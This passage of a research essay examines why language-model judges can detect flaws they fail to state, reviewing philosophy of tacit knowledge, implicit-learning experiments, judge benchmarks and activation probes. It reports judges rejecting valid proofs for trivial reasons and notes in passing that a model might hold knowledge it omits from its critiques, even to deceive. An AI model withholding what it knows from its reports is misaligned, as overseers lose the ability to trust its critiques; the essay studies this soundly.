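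Horsey also doubts that the skill is as hard to put into words as the experts suggest. Instructors teach it by showing students rare or confusing chicks and pointing out the features that matter. In his view, experts keep using those features but stop noticing them once practice makes the process automatic. He compares them to fluent readers, who feel that they take in whole words at a glance. In experiments, these readers often accept "rows" as the name of a flower because it sounds like "rose", which suggests that they unconsciously convert letters into sounds. On this view, an expert's failure to name a cue doesn't show that the cue is hard to name. Similarly, when a model detects a flaw but writes a useless critique, that may not show that the cue it used is hard to name.

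Bird-watchers use the word "jizz" for the overall look that lets them recognize a bird too far away for them to make out any single feature. They generally want objective confirmation before trusting such an identification. Horsey describes a crowd that gathered to see a wader whose jizz nobody recognized. When it landed nearby, they saw that it was a very common species that had lost its tail.

Philosophers who think that knowledge requires reasons would approve of the bird-watchers' caution. They hold that a knower must have grounds for a verdict, even a reliable one, and strict versions of the view require the knower to be able to state those grounds. On a strict version, a model that can't put a flaw into words doesn't know what the flaw is, and perhaps doesn't know that the answer is flawed either. This is close to Jain's reply to the OpenAI blog post. The strict version rules out the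 "cannot" in "cannot or do not articulate" by definition, because it doesn't count a verdict as knowledge if the model is unable to give reasons for it, though a model might still know reasons that it does not give.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that much knowledge is tacit. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), giving the example that people can recognize a face among many others without being able to say how. If he is right, step 5 can be true of a model that is unable to explain itself. But his view also undermines step 3. If people and models often represent things that they can't put into words, no special obstacle is needed to explain a missing critique. Polanyi also noticed that witnesses could convey much more of a face once the police gave them pictures of noses and mouths to choose from, so how much someone can tell depends partly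 on the means they have for telling it.

Philosophers developed these accounts with people in mind. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose requirements for language models. They consider an internal representation belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent (it respects logic and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded), uniform across subjects, and used by the model to decide what to output. The last requirement matters most for the gap, because a network can contain information it never uses.

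Herrmann and Levinstein cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark as an example of how to test whether a model uses a representation. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true while shifting its activations from the pattern typical of true statements to that of false ones. If the shift reliably makes the model's answers worse, the model was probably using those activations to represent truth.

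A similar experiment could test step 2. Suppose a researcher could find and erase the model's representation of one mismatch, such as the mother who replaced the father in the misleading summary from 2022. If the verdict then changed from "flawed" to "flawless", the model had been using that information to judge the summary, and a critique that didn't mention it would leave out something the model believed, in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense. If the verdict stayed the same, the model didn't need that information to reach it and may have been reacting to something else.

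Herrmann and Levinstein warn that it is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses a grammatical feature. If a researcher changes the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". A belief's effect on the output can't be predicted so exactly, because the output also depends on what else the model is doing. They point out that true beliefs would help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to tell the truth. A model that omits a flaw from its critique may therefore still have used its knowledge of that flaw in some other way.

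Their coherence requirement causes a problem for the 2022 scores. The probability that an answer has some flaw can't be lower than the probability that it has one particular flaw. Yet for eight of the ten published answers, the critiqueability score was lower than the model's helpfulness score for at least one critique. A summary about Noël Oakeshott's family had a critiqueability score of 0.480, which leans slightly towards "no flaws", but the critique that it should give her children's names had a helpfulness score of 0.948.

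These two numbers contradict each other as beliefs about the summary, but they are consistent as predictions about labelers, who readily accept criticisms they wouldn't have thought of themselves. This makes it harder to treat either score as a direct measure of what the model knows about an answer.

### Two tests for knowledge that nobody can report

Psychologists have long argued over people who do well at a task but can't say what they have learned. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed the experiments that seemed to show unconscious learning and concluded that none had satisfactorily established it. The two criteria they used both concern the match between a test of performance and a test of report, so they apply to language models without any assumption about consciousness.

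The information criterion requires the report test to target the information that improves performance. Otherwise people may be using other information, which they could report if asked. The sensitivity criterion requires the report test to detect all the relevant knowledge, or at least to detect it as well as the performance test does, because a less sensitive test will make reportable knowledge look unreportable.

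Shanks and St. John illustrate both with a 1987 experiment by Lewicki and colleagues. A target appeared in one of four quarters of a screen, and people pressed the matching button as fast as they could. The trials came in groups of seven, and the positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined the position on trial 7. Over the course of 4,608 groups, people became faster on the seventh trial, and they slowed down again when the experimenters changed the rules, but none of them came close to stating a rule.

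However, Lewicki and colleagues accepted only a complete rule as a correct report, and people could speed up without knowing one. If the target was in quarter A on trial 6, it was twice as likely to appear in A or D on trial 7 as in B or C. A person who had learned only this, and could say so, would have been classified as unaware. The report test was probably also less sensitive than the task, because the screen, the keyboard and the rhythm of the trials prompted people only during the task.

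The 2022 experiment does poorly on the information criterion. Any information that helps predict a labeler's complaint can improve D, but the critic had to state one specific, legitimate shortcoming. In the addition task, a critique counted only if it gave a wrong digit and its correct value, so a model that could detect only that the total was too large could not express this in a valid critique. Someone who had learned only part of Lewicki's rule would be in a similar position.

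The summarization samples contain partial reports of this sort. The model wrote that an answer about the tension in a story, which scored 0.879, "misrepresents the text". The labeler rejected this critique but accepted a more specific one, that the story gave no evidence of a character's anger. In the experiment where labelers could edit the model's critiques, one labeler started from the bare remark that an answer was incorrect and added what had happened in the story. Both vague critiques would fail a strict test, though each conveyed something true.

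The design does better on sensitivity. Shanks and St. John recommend making the two tests as alike as possible, so that only the instructions differ. Joint training comes close to this, but a score can reveal weaker information than a critique can. A comparison of two answers is correct if the critiqueability score is even slightly higher for the worse one, say 0.52 against 0.50, whereas a critique has to be a complete, correct sentence.

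Suppose that each critique the model writes has a 10% chance of naming the real flaw. A single critique will miss it nine times out of ten. If the attempts are independent, at least one of eight will name it with probability

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$$

Eight critiques did better than one in 2022, so the single-critique test had missed things the model could put into words. Eight still fell short of the verdicts, but more attempts might have recovered more of the remainder, so the shortfall doesn't show a limit on what the model could articulate. The test on misleading summaries is somewhat better evidence of such a limit, because the benefit of extra critiques seemed to level off.

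Shanks and St. John add that the instructions for a report test should encourage people to report as much as they can. The 2022 critic's training did not reward it for reporting everything it had detected.

Making both tests multiple choice would make them more alike. A researcher could show the model an answer with a planted flaw and a list of four possible flaws, then compare how often it picks the right flaw with how often it judges the answer correctly, after allowing for chance. But asking about knowledge can create it. In one study that Shanks and St. John cite, people seemed aware of 18% of the relationships on a later recognition test, but 77% when they also had to estimate their awareness during learning. A list of possible flaws might lead a model to notice something it had missed when it gave its verdict. Recognizing a flaw on a list is also easier than describing one, so success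 would not prove that the model could have written the critique.

No version of these tests can show that a model is unable to report something it knows. Reber (2013) blames much of the controversy in memory research on definitions based on an absence, such as the absence of awareness, because they require researchers to prove a negative. Even if many critiques fail to mention a flaw, a different prompt might still elicit it. It is therefore much easier to find evidence that a model does not articulate its knowledge than evidence that it cannot.

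### The gap as a test of whether models understand values

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *ValueDCG*, adapt the gap to measure whether a model understands human values such as benevolence, tradition and power. They argue that a model understands a value only if it has both "know what" and "know why". To test "know what", they ask the model whether a short text expresses a given value, which calls for a verdict, as does judging whether an answer is flawed. To test "know why", they ask the model to explain the correct label, rewrite the text to express the opposite value, and argue against a different interpretation. GPT-4o rates each of these three responses from 1 to 5.

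Zhang and colleagues tested four Llama models on thirteen values. Every model's average "know why" score was higher than its average "know what" score (71.8 against 51.5 for the largest). However, Zhang and colleagues gave the models the correct label before asking for an explanation, so a model could give a good explanation for a label it would not have chosen. The difference therefore shouldn't be read as a negative CD gap. They suggest that models may be fabricating plausible reasons from the context. They also caution that comparing the two scores can't show which ability is stronger within a single model, even though their measure subtracts one from the other.

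The conclusion that understanding declines as models grow is based on the average gap, which rises from 23.4 for the smallest Llama 2 model to 26.0 for the largest. That rise depends on averaging the absolute difference for each value, which treats recognizing a value better than explaining it the same as the reverse. For example, the largest model scored 94.4 for recognizing conformity and 80.0 for explaining it, which counts as a gap of 14.4. Without the absolute values, the difference between the two average scores shrinks slightly with size, from about 22 points to about 20.

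An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Value Understanding in Language Models through Discriminator-Critique Gap* (Zhang, 2023), used different questions and models. It reports that scale strongly affected "know what" but had little effect on "know why", which was high throughout. The later version describes "know why" as the ability that improves faster with size.

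## Correct verdicts that do not depend on seeing the flaw

A model can reach a correct verdict without representing the flaw. It may guess, or rely on something that tends to accompany flaws, such as a careless style. In either case, the model gives no critique because it has not represented the flaw it would need to describe.

### Lucky guesses

Suppose a judge has to say which of two answers is flawed and is right 80% of the time. A coin toss would be right half the time, so some of its successes are probably luck. If it detects the flaw in a share *k* of the pairs and guesses in the rest, then

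$$k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - k) = 0.8$$

which makes *k* 0.6. Out of 100 pairs, the judge detects the flaw in 60 and guesses in 40, and 20 of the guesses happen to be right. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use the general form of this correction to compare tests that have different numbers of options:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

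So the judge reached 20 of its 80 correct verdicts without detecting the flaw. If the same model names the flaw in 60 of the 100 flawed answers, the raw figures differ by 20 points, even though its critiques may have named every flaw it detected.

The correction assumes that every wrong verdict is an unlucky guess, which is rarely true of real judges. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had seven models choose between a sound answer and one with a planted error, and showed them each pair in both orders. GPT-4o-mini chose the sound answer both times for 61.0% of pairs and the flawed answer both times for 19.9%. For the other 19.1%, its choice changed with the order. Its average accuracy across both orders was therefore 70.6%, which the formula corrects to 41%. But only the choices that changed with the order look like guesses. In the 19.9% of pairs it got wrong both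 times, something consistently drew the model to the flawed answer, and the same thing may have drawn it to the sound answer in other pairs.

The formula can't remove successes of that kind. If the shorter answer is the sound one in 80% of pairs, a judge that always picks the shorter answer scores 80%, and it still scores 60% after the correction even though it has detected no flaws.

### Cues that accompany flaws

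Answer length affects judges' verdicts. Li and colleagues padded the flawed answer in each pair to about twice its length, keeping the error and leaving the sound answer unchanged. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 33% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 6%. Padding may make an error harder to find, but judge models are also known to prefer long answers, and a judge that chose an answer for its length would have no error to name.

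Saunders and colleagues raise the possibility that a judge recognizes from the writing style which labeler wrote an answer. Suppose two labelers each wrote half of a set of summaries, and 70% of the first labeler's summaries are flawed but only 30% of the second's. A judge that recognizes their styles, and calls all of the first labeler's summaries flawed and all of the second's sound, is right 70% of the time without checking any claims against the passage. Its reason, put into words, would be something like "this person often leaves things out", which is no use as a critique of a particular summary.

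In the 2022 test on misleading summaries, the same labeler wrote each honest summary and its misleading partner, so a model couldn't tell the two apart by recognizing the author. It might still do so by recognizing how people write when they are trying to mislead.

A judge can expect a mistake in the answer to a hard question, such as a sum with a lot of carrying, without knowing what the mistake is. Pairing answers to the same question removed this cue from the main 2022 measurement, but the critiqueability score of a single answer can still reflect the question's difficulty.

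A judge can also do well by knowing how often proofs are flawed. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, assembled 16 AI-written proofs of research-level problems. Mathematicians had refereed the proofs and found 13 flawed and three correct, so a judge that rejected every proof without reading it would be right 81% of the time.

Some LLM judges object indiscriminately. In the pilot for *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 answers that cited a document after a newer one had replaced it. The researchers had also written 48 control answers that cited the same documents as of a date before the replacement existed, so the citations were correct. Qwen raised the same kind of objection to 43 of these. It apparently objected to old documents and ignored the dates. Its catch rate alone looked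 as good as that of much stronger models. After the researchers added two worked examples to the prompt, its false alarms fell to 5 of 48.

A sounder method is for the judge to solve the problem itself and compare results. If it gets 14 and the answer given is 17, it has good reason to call the answer flawed. But it may not have followed the answer's reasoning, and then it can't identify where that reasoning went wrong. This didn't matter on the multiple-choice task RACE, where a corrected answer counted as a critique, but it matters a lot when the answer is a page of physics.

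Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *FindTheFlaws* that judges use final answers this way. They collected worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors in the flawed ones. When they looked at common failures on arguments about computer programs, they found that models seemed to spot faulty reasoning more easily when it led to a wrong conclusion than when it led to a right one.

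A model that is told a solution is flawed, and is given a correct one to compare it with, may still fail to find the flaw. Recchia and colleagues gave a model a correct and a flawed solution to each problem, labeled as such, and asked it to identify the first error in the flawed one. Its answer matched the experts' on 93% of problems that apply a known theorem, but on only 74% of graduate-level science questions.

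### Scoring the reason as well as the verdict

If a judge relies on cues like these, its verdicts should often be right even when its reasons are wrong. Several recent benchmarks score verdicts and reasons separately.

Li and colleagues asked each judge for a short explanation followed by its choice, then examined the explanations from cases where the choice was right. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked these explanations against the planted error and accepted only those that identified it. On 245 hard items, each of which at least one of the seven judges had got wrong, the share of accepted explanations ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

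The 95% intervals for those two figures are wide (11–78% and 75–100%) because each judge's figure probably comes from about a dozen explanations at most, not from all 245 items. Li and colleagues scored 100 explanations per judge across the whole benchmark, and the hard items make up about 12% of it. The 44% looks like 4 out of 9, and the 92% like 11 out of 12. The judges are also dated, released in 2024 and 2025. The hard-item figures are too weak to rank the judges, let alone to predict how today's strongest models would do.

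The sample from the whole benchmark is more useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the evaluator, accepted 622 of 700 explanations (89%). A human annotator reviewed all 78 rejected explanations and thought 10 did identify the error, which would raise the share to 90%. The evaluator was therefore a little too strict, mainly with answers whose flaw was a missing condition. The annotator also checked 42 of the accepted explanations and agreed with every one, though seeing the evaluator's decisions may have encouraged agreement.

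That leaves about one correct verdict in ten without the right reason, so unstated knowledge could explain at most a tenth of the correct verdicts. Some were surely guesses. However, these judges had an easier job than the 2022 critic, which saw one answer at a time. They could compare the sound answer with the flawed one, describe the difference and then choose.

Judging a mathematical proof with nothing to compare it to is much harder. For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts explained what was wrong with the invalid proofs and marked the first error in each that broke the whole argument. Eleven models then judged the proofs and listed the errors they found, and another model compared these lists with the experts' notes.

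When scoring took reasons into account, a model earned full credit for a correct rejection only if it named every relevant error and raised no serious false ones. It generally earned 0.75 if it found the fatal error but its answer was otherwise imperfect, and 0.5 if it missed the fatal error. The last column of the table below divides each model's credit by its share of correct rejections.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Score on invalid proofs when reasons count | Average credit per correct rejection |
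|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 0.79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 0.77 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 50.3 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 0.92 |

Across all eleven models, the score on invalid proofs fell by an average of 12.3 points when reasons counted. That drop understates the problem, because a judge that misses the fatal error still gets half credit. The half credit also makes it hard to tell from the scores what share of verdicts were unexplained. GPT-5.5's average of 0.75 could mean that it always found the fatal error but never gave a perfect list, or that half its lists were perfect and the other half missed the fatal error. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the fatal error in at most about 15% of its lists.

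GPT-5.5 also rejected 21% of the valid proofs. Kong and colleagues looked at 95 of these mistakes and attributed 94 to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. A judge this strict will also reject some invalid proofs for trivial reasons. If it does so equally often whenever it misses the real flaw, it actually detects the flaw in

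$$\frac{0.733 - 0.211}{1 - 0.211} \approx 0.66$$

of the invalid proofs, and is right by accident about another 7%. At half credit each, these accidents would account for 3.6 of the 18.2 points that GPT-5.5 loses when reasons count. The other 14.6 points come from incomplete lists, false errors and further rejections that missed the fatal flaw, in unknown proportions. Only the last of these would be cases where the model rejected a proof without reporting what was really wrong with it.

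Claude Opus 4.8 rejected barely half as many invalid proofs as GPT-5.5, but when it rejected one, its reasons usually matched the experts'. The verdicts differ partly because GPT-5.5 objects more readily.

On 31 problems used to test both skills, Kong and colleagues found that models that wrote better proofs also scored higher at judging invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78). This could happen if the models compared each proof with one of their own, or if writing and checking proofs drew on the same understanding. The correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

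They also trained their own verifier with reinforcement learning. When they rewarded it for its reasons as well as its verdicts, it rejected 72% of invalid proofs, compared with 67% when they rewarded verdicts alone, and did no worse on valid proofs. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the improvement is tentative. If it holds up, it suggests that rewarding verdicts alone leaves a model relying partly on weaker cues.

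The 16 refereed proofs from Barkallah and colleagues are harder still. A judge gets credit for each error it describes in a way that matches the referees' report. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the 24 errors, and pooling several runs barely raised this. A single run found 66% when the model first rewrote each proof as short, self-contained blocks and then checked them separately. With either method, roughly a quarter of its objections matched nothing the referees had reported, so a model could easily reject one of these proofs without finding what was wrong with it.

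### When a mismatch is not a wrong reason

People do surprisingly badly on this kind of scoring. Recchia and colleagues had programmers judge 633 faulty arguments about whether a program worked. The programmers recognized 92% of the arguments as faulty, but their explanations matched the reference expert's in only 60% of cases. This gap of about a third is more likely to come from the scoring than from guesswork. Many of the arguments probably had several flaws, or the programmer and the expert described the same flaw so differently that the grading model did not count them as a match. Any benchmark that compares a judge's reason with a single expert's will mark some good reasons as wrong.

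On the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but clearly worse at naming the errors. Strict grading alone is unlikely to explain this, because all three models faced the same items and the same grader. Either GPT-4o relied more on cues other than the errors, or it detected as much as the others but expressed less of it. Recchia and colleagues consider both possibilities, describing the difference as one of "ability (or predilection)".

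The study of replaced documents avoids the matching problem by having judges pick their reasons from a short list. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could read summaries of the old and new documents, it objected to 43 of the 48 bad citations and gave the right reason for all 43. In the pilot, where it saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 bad citations but gave the right reason for 11. So the correct verdicts without correct reasons appeared when the model had little information. If they had come from knowledge it couldn't express, there is no obvious reason why showing it the summaries should have eliminated them.

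However, a judge can also give the right reason by relying on a cue. The researchers included 48 decoys, in which a newer document had updated the cited one without replacing it. When given both summaries, each of the four judges wrongly reported a replacement in six to nine decoys, all of which had nearly identical titles. Gemma 4 26B caught 29 of 33 real replacements when the titles matched but only 2 of 15 when they didn't. The judges seem to have treated similar titles as a sign of replacement. That cue is often right in this collection of internet standards, because a new version usually repeats its predecessor's title. A judge can therefore state the flaw correctly when it has only made a good guess that the flaw is there.

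A fixed list of reasons can also hide problems that a model detects. In another condition, the researchers gave the judges a record that wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. Gemini had caught 23 of these from the summaries alone, but with the record it caught one and passed the rest without comment. When the researchers added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of reasons, Gemini chose that option for 14 of the 24. For those citations, at least, it could detect a problem that its earlier reply had left out. GPT-5.5 chose the new option twice and Claude Opus 4.5 never did, so their failure to report the disagreement needs another explanation.

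### Changing the flaw and nothing else

All of this evidence is indirect because researchers infer the cause of a verdict from the judge's stated reason. They can test the cause directly by changing only the flaw.

The usual way to rule out other cues is to build minimal pairs, two versions of an answer that differ only in the flaw. Both versions have the same question, author and style, and nearly the same length, so the judge can't use any of these to tell which one is flawed. The control answers that exposed Qwen work the same way, keeping the citation and changing only the date.

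Planting a flaw can leave traces, though. The altered sentence might be slightly clumsy, or typical of the model that wrote it. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o plant the errors in their benchmark, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 plant new ones in 200 of the same answers. GPT-4o rated the two sets about equally subtle, but all seven judges did worse on Claude's errors, by about 18 points on average. Claude's errors may just be harder to find, but GPT-4o's edits may also have a recognizable style that gave the judges some help.

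A third version of each answer would help separate these explanations. The same model would make an edit of the same size in the same place, but leave the answer correct. A judge that detects tampering will reject both edited versions, while a judge that detects the flaw will reject only the flawed one. This control would be especially useful for discriminators like the ones OpenAI trained in 2024, because they were trained to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code.

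To test whether a verdict depends on a flaw, a researcher can fix the flaw in an answer the judge has rejected, then ask the judge again. If the verdict flips, the flaw caused the original verdict. If it doesn't, the judge was reacting to something else, which could be a cue or an unnoticed second flaw.

The 2022 paper already contains a suitable example. Its model revised the summary of the Minecraft story by adding "in the video game Minecraft" after "medieval kingdom", and changed almost nothing else. If the critiqueability score dropped sharply after this edit, the missing setting must have accounted for much of the original verdict. Saunders and colleagues did compare the model's scores for original and revised summaries, but they did so to decide which version to keep.

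A researcher can also use repair to test a critique, by fixing the flaw it names, whether or not that is the flaw experts care about. For example, all five critiques of the Pompeo summary were about one misspelled word. If correcting that word did not change the score, the critiques would not have given the reason for the verdict.

Kong and colleagues used repaired proofs for training rather than testing. They first trained their verifier on additional difficult proofs, most of them invalid, after which it accepted only 57% of valid proofs. They then added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired by following the experts' corrections. The verifier now accepted 81% of valid proofs, while its rejection rate for invalid ones fell from 80% to 77%. Before the repaired proofs were added, it had probably learned that proofs of this general kind tend to be wrong. Adding sound proofs of the same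 kind made that pattern useless for predicting the verdict, so training favored looking for the flaw more than it had before.

Even a judge that passes these tests may not know what the flaw is. Casting out nines, which checks arithmetic using digit sums, would reject the wrong total in the 2022 paper's sample sum and accept the correct one, 1,405,629, without identifying the wrong digit. To expose a method like this, a researcher has to choose flaws that leave the suspected cue unchanged. Swapping two digits of the correct total gives 1,045,629, which is wrong but has the same digit sum, so casting out nines would accept it, while a model that had worked out the correct digits would reject it.

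## What a model's activations reveal about errors it does not report

A model can reach correct verdicts by relying on cues such as length or style, but its activations provide a different kind of evidence. If a probe can find information about an error that the output leaves out, the model contains information it does not report. Researchers have looked for such information in models working on facts, logical arguments, arithmetic and medical cases.

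### Ranking answers with a probe

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether language models hold more facts than they state. Their definition of knowledge depends only on ranking. Take a question with several plausible answers and pair each correct answer with each incorrect one. A scoring method *S* gives every answer a number, and the model's knowledge according to *S* is

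$$\frac{\text{pairs in which } S \text{ scores the correct answer higher}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}$$

Some scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities, while others use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses activations ranks more pairs correctly than every method that uses only output probabilities.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for six answers from Google's Gemma 2 9B:

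| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

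Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. The model is more likely to write "Volvo" than any wrong answer except "BMW", but less likely to write "Volvo Buses" than any wrong answer, so ranking by probability gets three pairs right. The probe ranks all eight correctly. However, it scores every answer below 0.5, including "Volvo Buses", so it would have rejected them all if used as a yes-or-no classifier with that cutoff.

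The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered each question 1,000 times. Another model marked the answers, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. They trained a linear probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, so that it would learn to distinguish between answers to the same question rather than to recognize questions the model could answer.

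The probe beat every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the best output score ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Luck can't explain this, because the questions about spouses had an average of more than 200 different wrong answers each, and a random ranking would almost never put the right one first.

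The best output-based score was always the model's probability of judging an answer correct. This score works like the 2022 critiqueability score, so the result is relevant to the discrimination–critique gap. It suggests that even the model's verdict may leave out some of the information the model holds. But Gekhman and colleagues tested only three output-based scores, and their definition requires the probe to beat every possible one. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labeled questions, while the output scores used only prompts. Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned their discriminator, and a model fine-tuned to judge these answers might have matched the probe.

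The practical benefit was also modest. When the probe chose among the 1,000 sampled answers, it was correct 23.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the answer the model was most likely to write. Adding correct answers where the samples lacked them raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%.

### What else a probe can learn

A probe might learn a task from its training labels rather than read the result off the model's activations. For this reason, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares probes to craftspeople, whose success depends on their skill as well as their materials. Researchers had previously compared probes to thermometers, which only measure what is already there.

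Hewitt and Liang therefore introduced control tasks, which a probe can only learn by itself. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, then relabels the text to match. The activations can't contain these random labels, so any success on them comes from the probe's own learning. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

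$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. Barez and colleagues explain that its high accuracy then provides little information about the activations.

Control labels can also account for a particular cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether activations copied from a chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Activations from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. Shuffling the real labels among activations from the same position gives control probes the same positional cue. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other.

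Memorizing labels is unlikely to explain the *Inside-Out* result, because the test facts were new to the probe. Cues in the wording of the answers are a greater concern. In the Volvo example, only the two correct answers repeat a word from the question, so a rule that favored repeated words would also rank all eight pairs correctly. The training data may have encouraged such shortcuts. Each correct answer matched a database entry exactly, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. The probe could have learned to recognize the wording of database entries, which could also have helped it identify the correct answers that the researchers added from the same database.

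Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that this kind of shortcut can match or beat probes on new kinds of data. They used ten simple features of the answer's text, in the common set-up where a probe judges answers that the model has generated. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with output probabilities, but not with a classifier that uses only the text.

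Another possibility is that probes detect recall rather than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors that a model makes up from errors that it recalls in the same way as a fact, such as giving the city a person is famous for living in when asked where they were born. Detectors that use internal states did poorly on the recalled errors, with an AUROC of roughly 0.48 to 0.69 for Llama. In a related finding, *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that the truth signal depends on information flowing from the question when the model has the relevant knowledge, and on patterns in the model's own answer when it doesn't. If probes for flaws behave the same way, they will be weakest on plausible mistakes built from real associations, which human reviewers are also likely to miss.

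### Verdicts lost just before the output

Information that a probe finds in a model's activations may also be present in its output probabilities, so even a sound probe result doesn't show that the information is hidden. Villuri and colleagues tested this by giving small models sets of premises and asking whether a conclusion followed. They made half of the 1,200 conclusions invalid with a single change to each. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "YES" every time, but a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 on types of argument that weren't in the probe's training data. The AUROC was 0.90 even when the valid and invalid conclusions used almost exactly the same words in a different order.

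The model seemed to know something it never reported, but most of the information was in its output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues looked at the margin

$$m = \log \frac{\Pr[\text{YES}]}{\Pr[\text{NO}]}$$

A model that always chooses the likelier word answers "YES" whenever the margin *m* is above zero. If valid conclusions have margins around 6 and invalid ones around 4, the margin ranks them perfectly, but the model answers "YES" to all of them. The model here behaved similarly. Its margin had an AUROC of 0.89, and moving the cutoff raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the margin had an AUROC of 0.98 and the probe 0.99, so the probe could add almost nothing.

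The 2022 critiqueability score is another way of writing this margin, since

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}] + \Pr[\text{No}]} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

A badly placed cutoff for judging answers correct does not change how the answers are ranked. Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking, so a bad cutoff could not have lowered the discrimination score (D) in the 2022 experiment. It also cannot explain the *Inside-Out* result, which compares rankings too.

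Villuri and colleagues found a larger hidden signal on a task the model could only partly do. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether a given end position was correct. On short paths, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the margin. On longer paths, both were close to chance, so there was little signal for either to detect.

In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) made a similar comparison for grammar on a much larger scale, using 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other has an agreement error, as in "many details remains to be worked out". They checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability, then asked it directly which one was correct. They call the difference in accuracy between the two tests the "inarticulate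 gap".

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the gap between accuracy measured by sentence probability and accuracy on direct questions shrank from 22.8 points at 1 billion parameters to 3.8 points at 27 billion in the seven languages with the most web data. In the languages with the least data, the gap stayed below 5 points because the models could barely tell the sentences apart by either method. Among the largest models from each family, Llama 3 8B had a gap of 21.9 points across all languages, while Gemma 4 31B did 6.2 points better when asked directly. Much of Gemma 4's reversal came from a loss of implicit ability during chat training, which lowered its sentence-probability accuracy from 85.6% to 76.1% and its direct-question accuracy by only 2 points.

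Chen and Jumelet measured only outputs, so their study can't show what the activations contain. They also didn't ask for a critique, since the model only had to answer "1" or "2". Still, the study separates grammatical knowledge from the ability to answer questions about it. A small model that can't follow the question will appear to have a lot of unstated knowledge, and the part of the gap caused by this should shrink as models improve.

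### Detecting planted errors and medical hazards

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, looked for signs of specific errors. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one. Some wrong answers were too high by one, while others were ten times too large or used the wrong unit. Across five set-ups with small Qwen and Llama models, the best probes distinguished corrupted conversations from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. In each of the four standard set-ups, the model expressed no doubt in any of 258 conversations.

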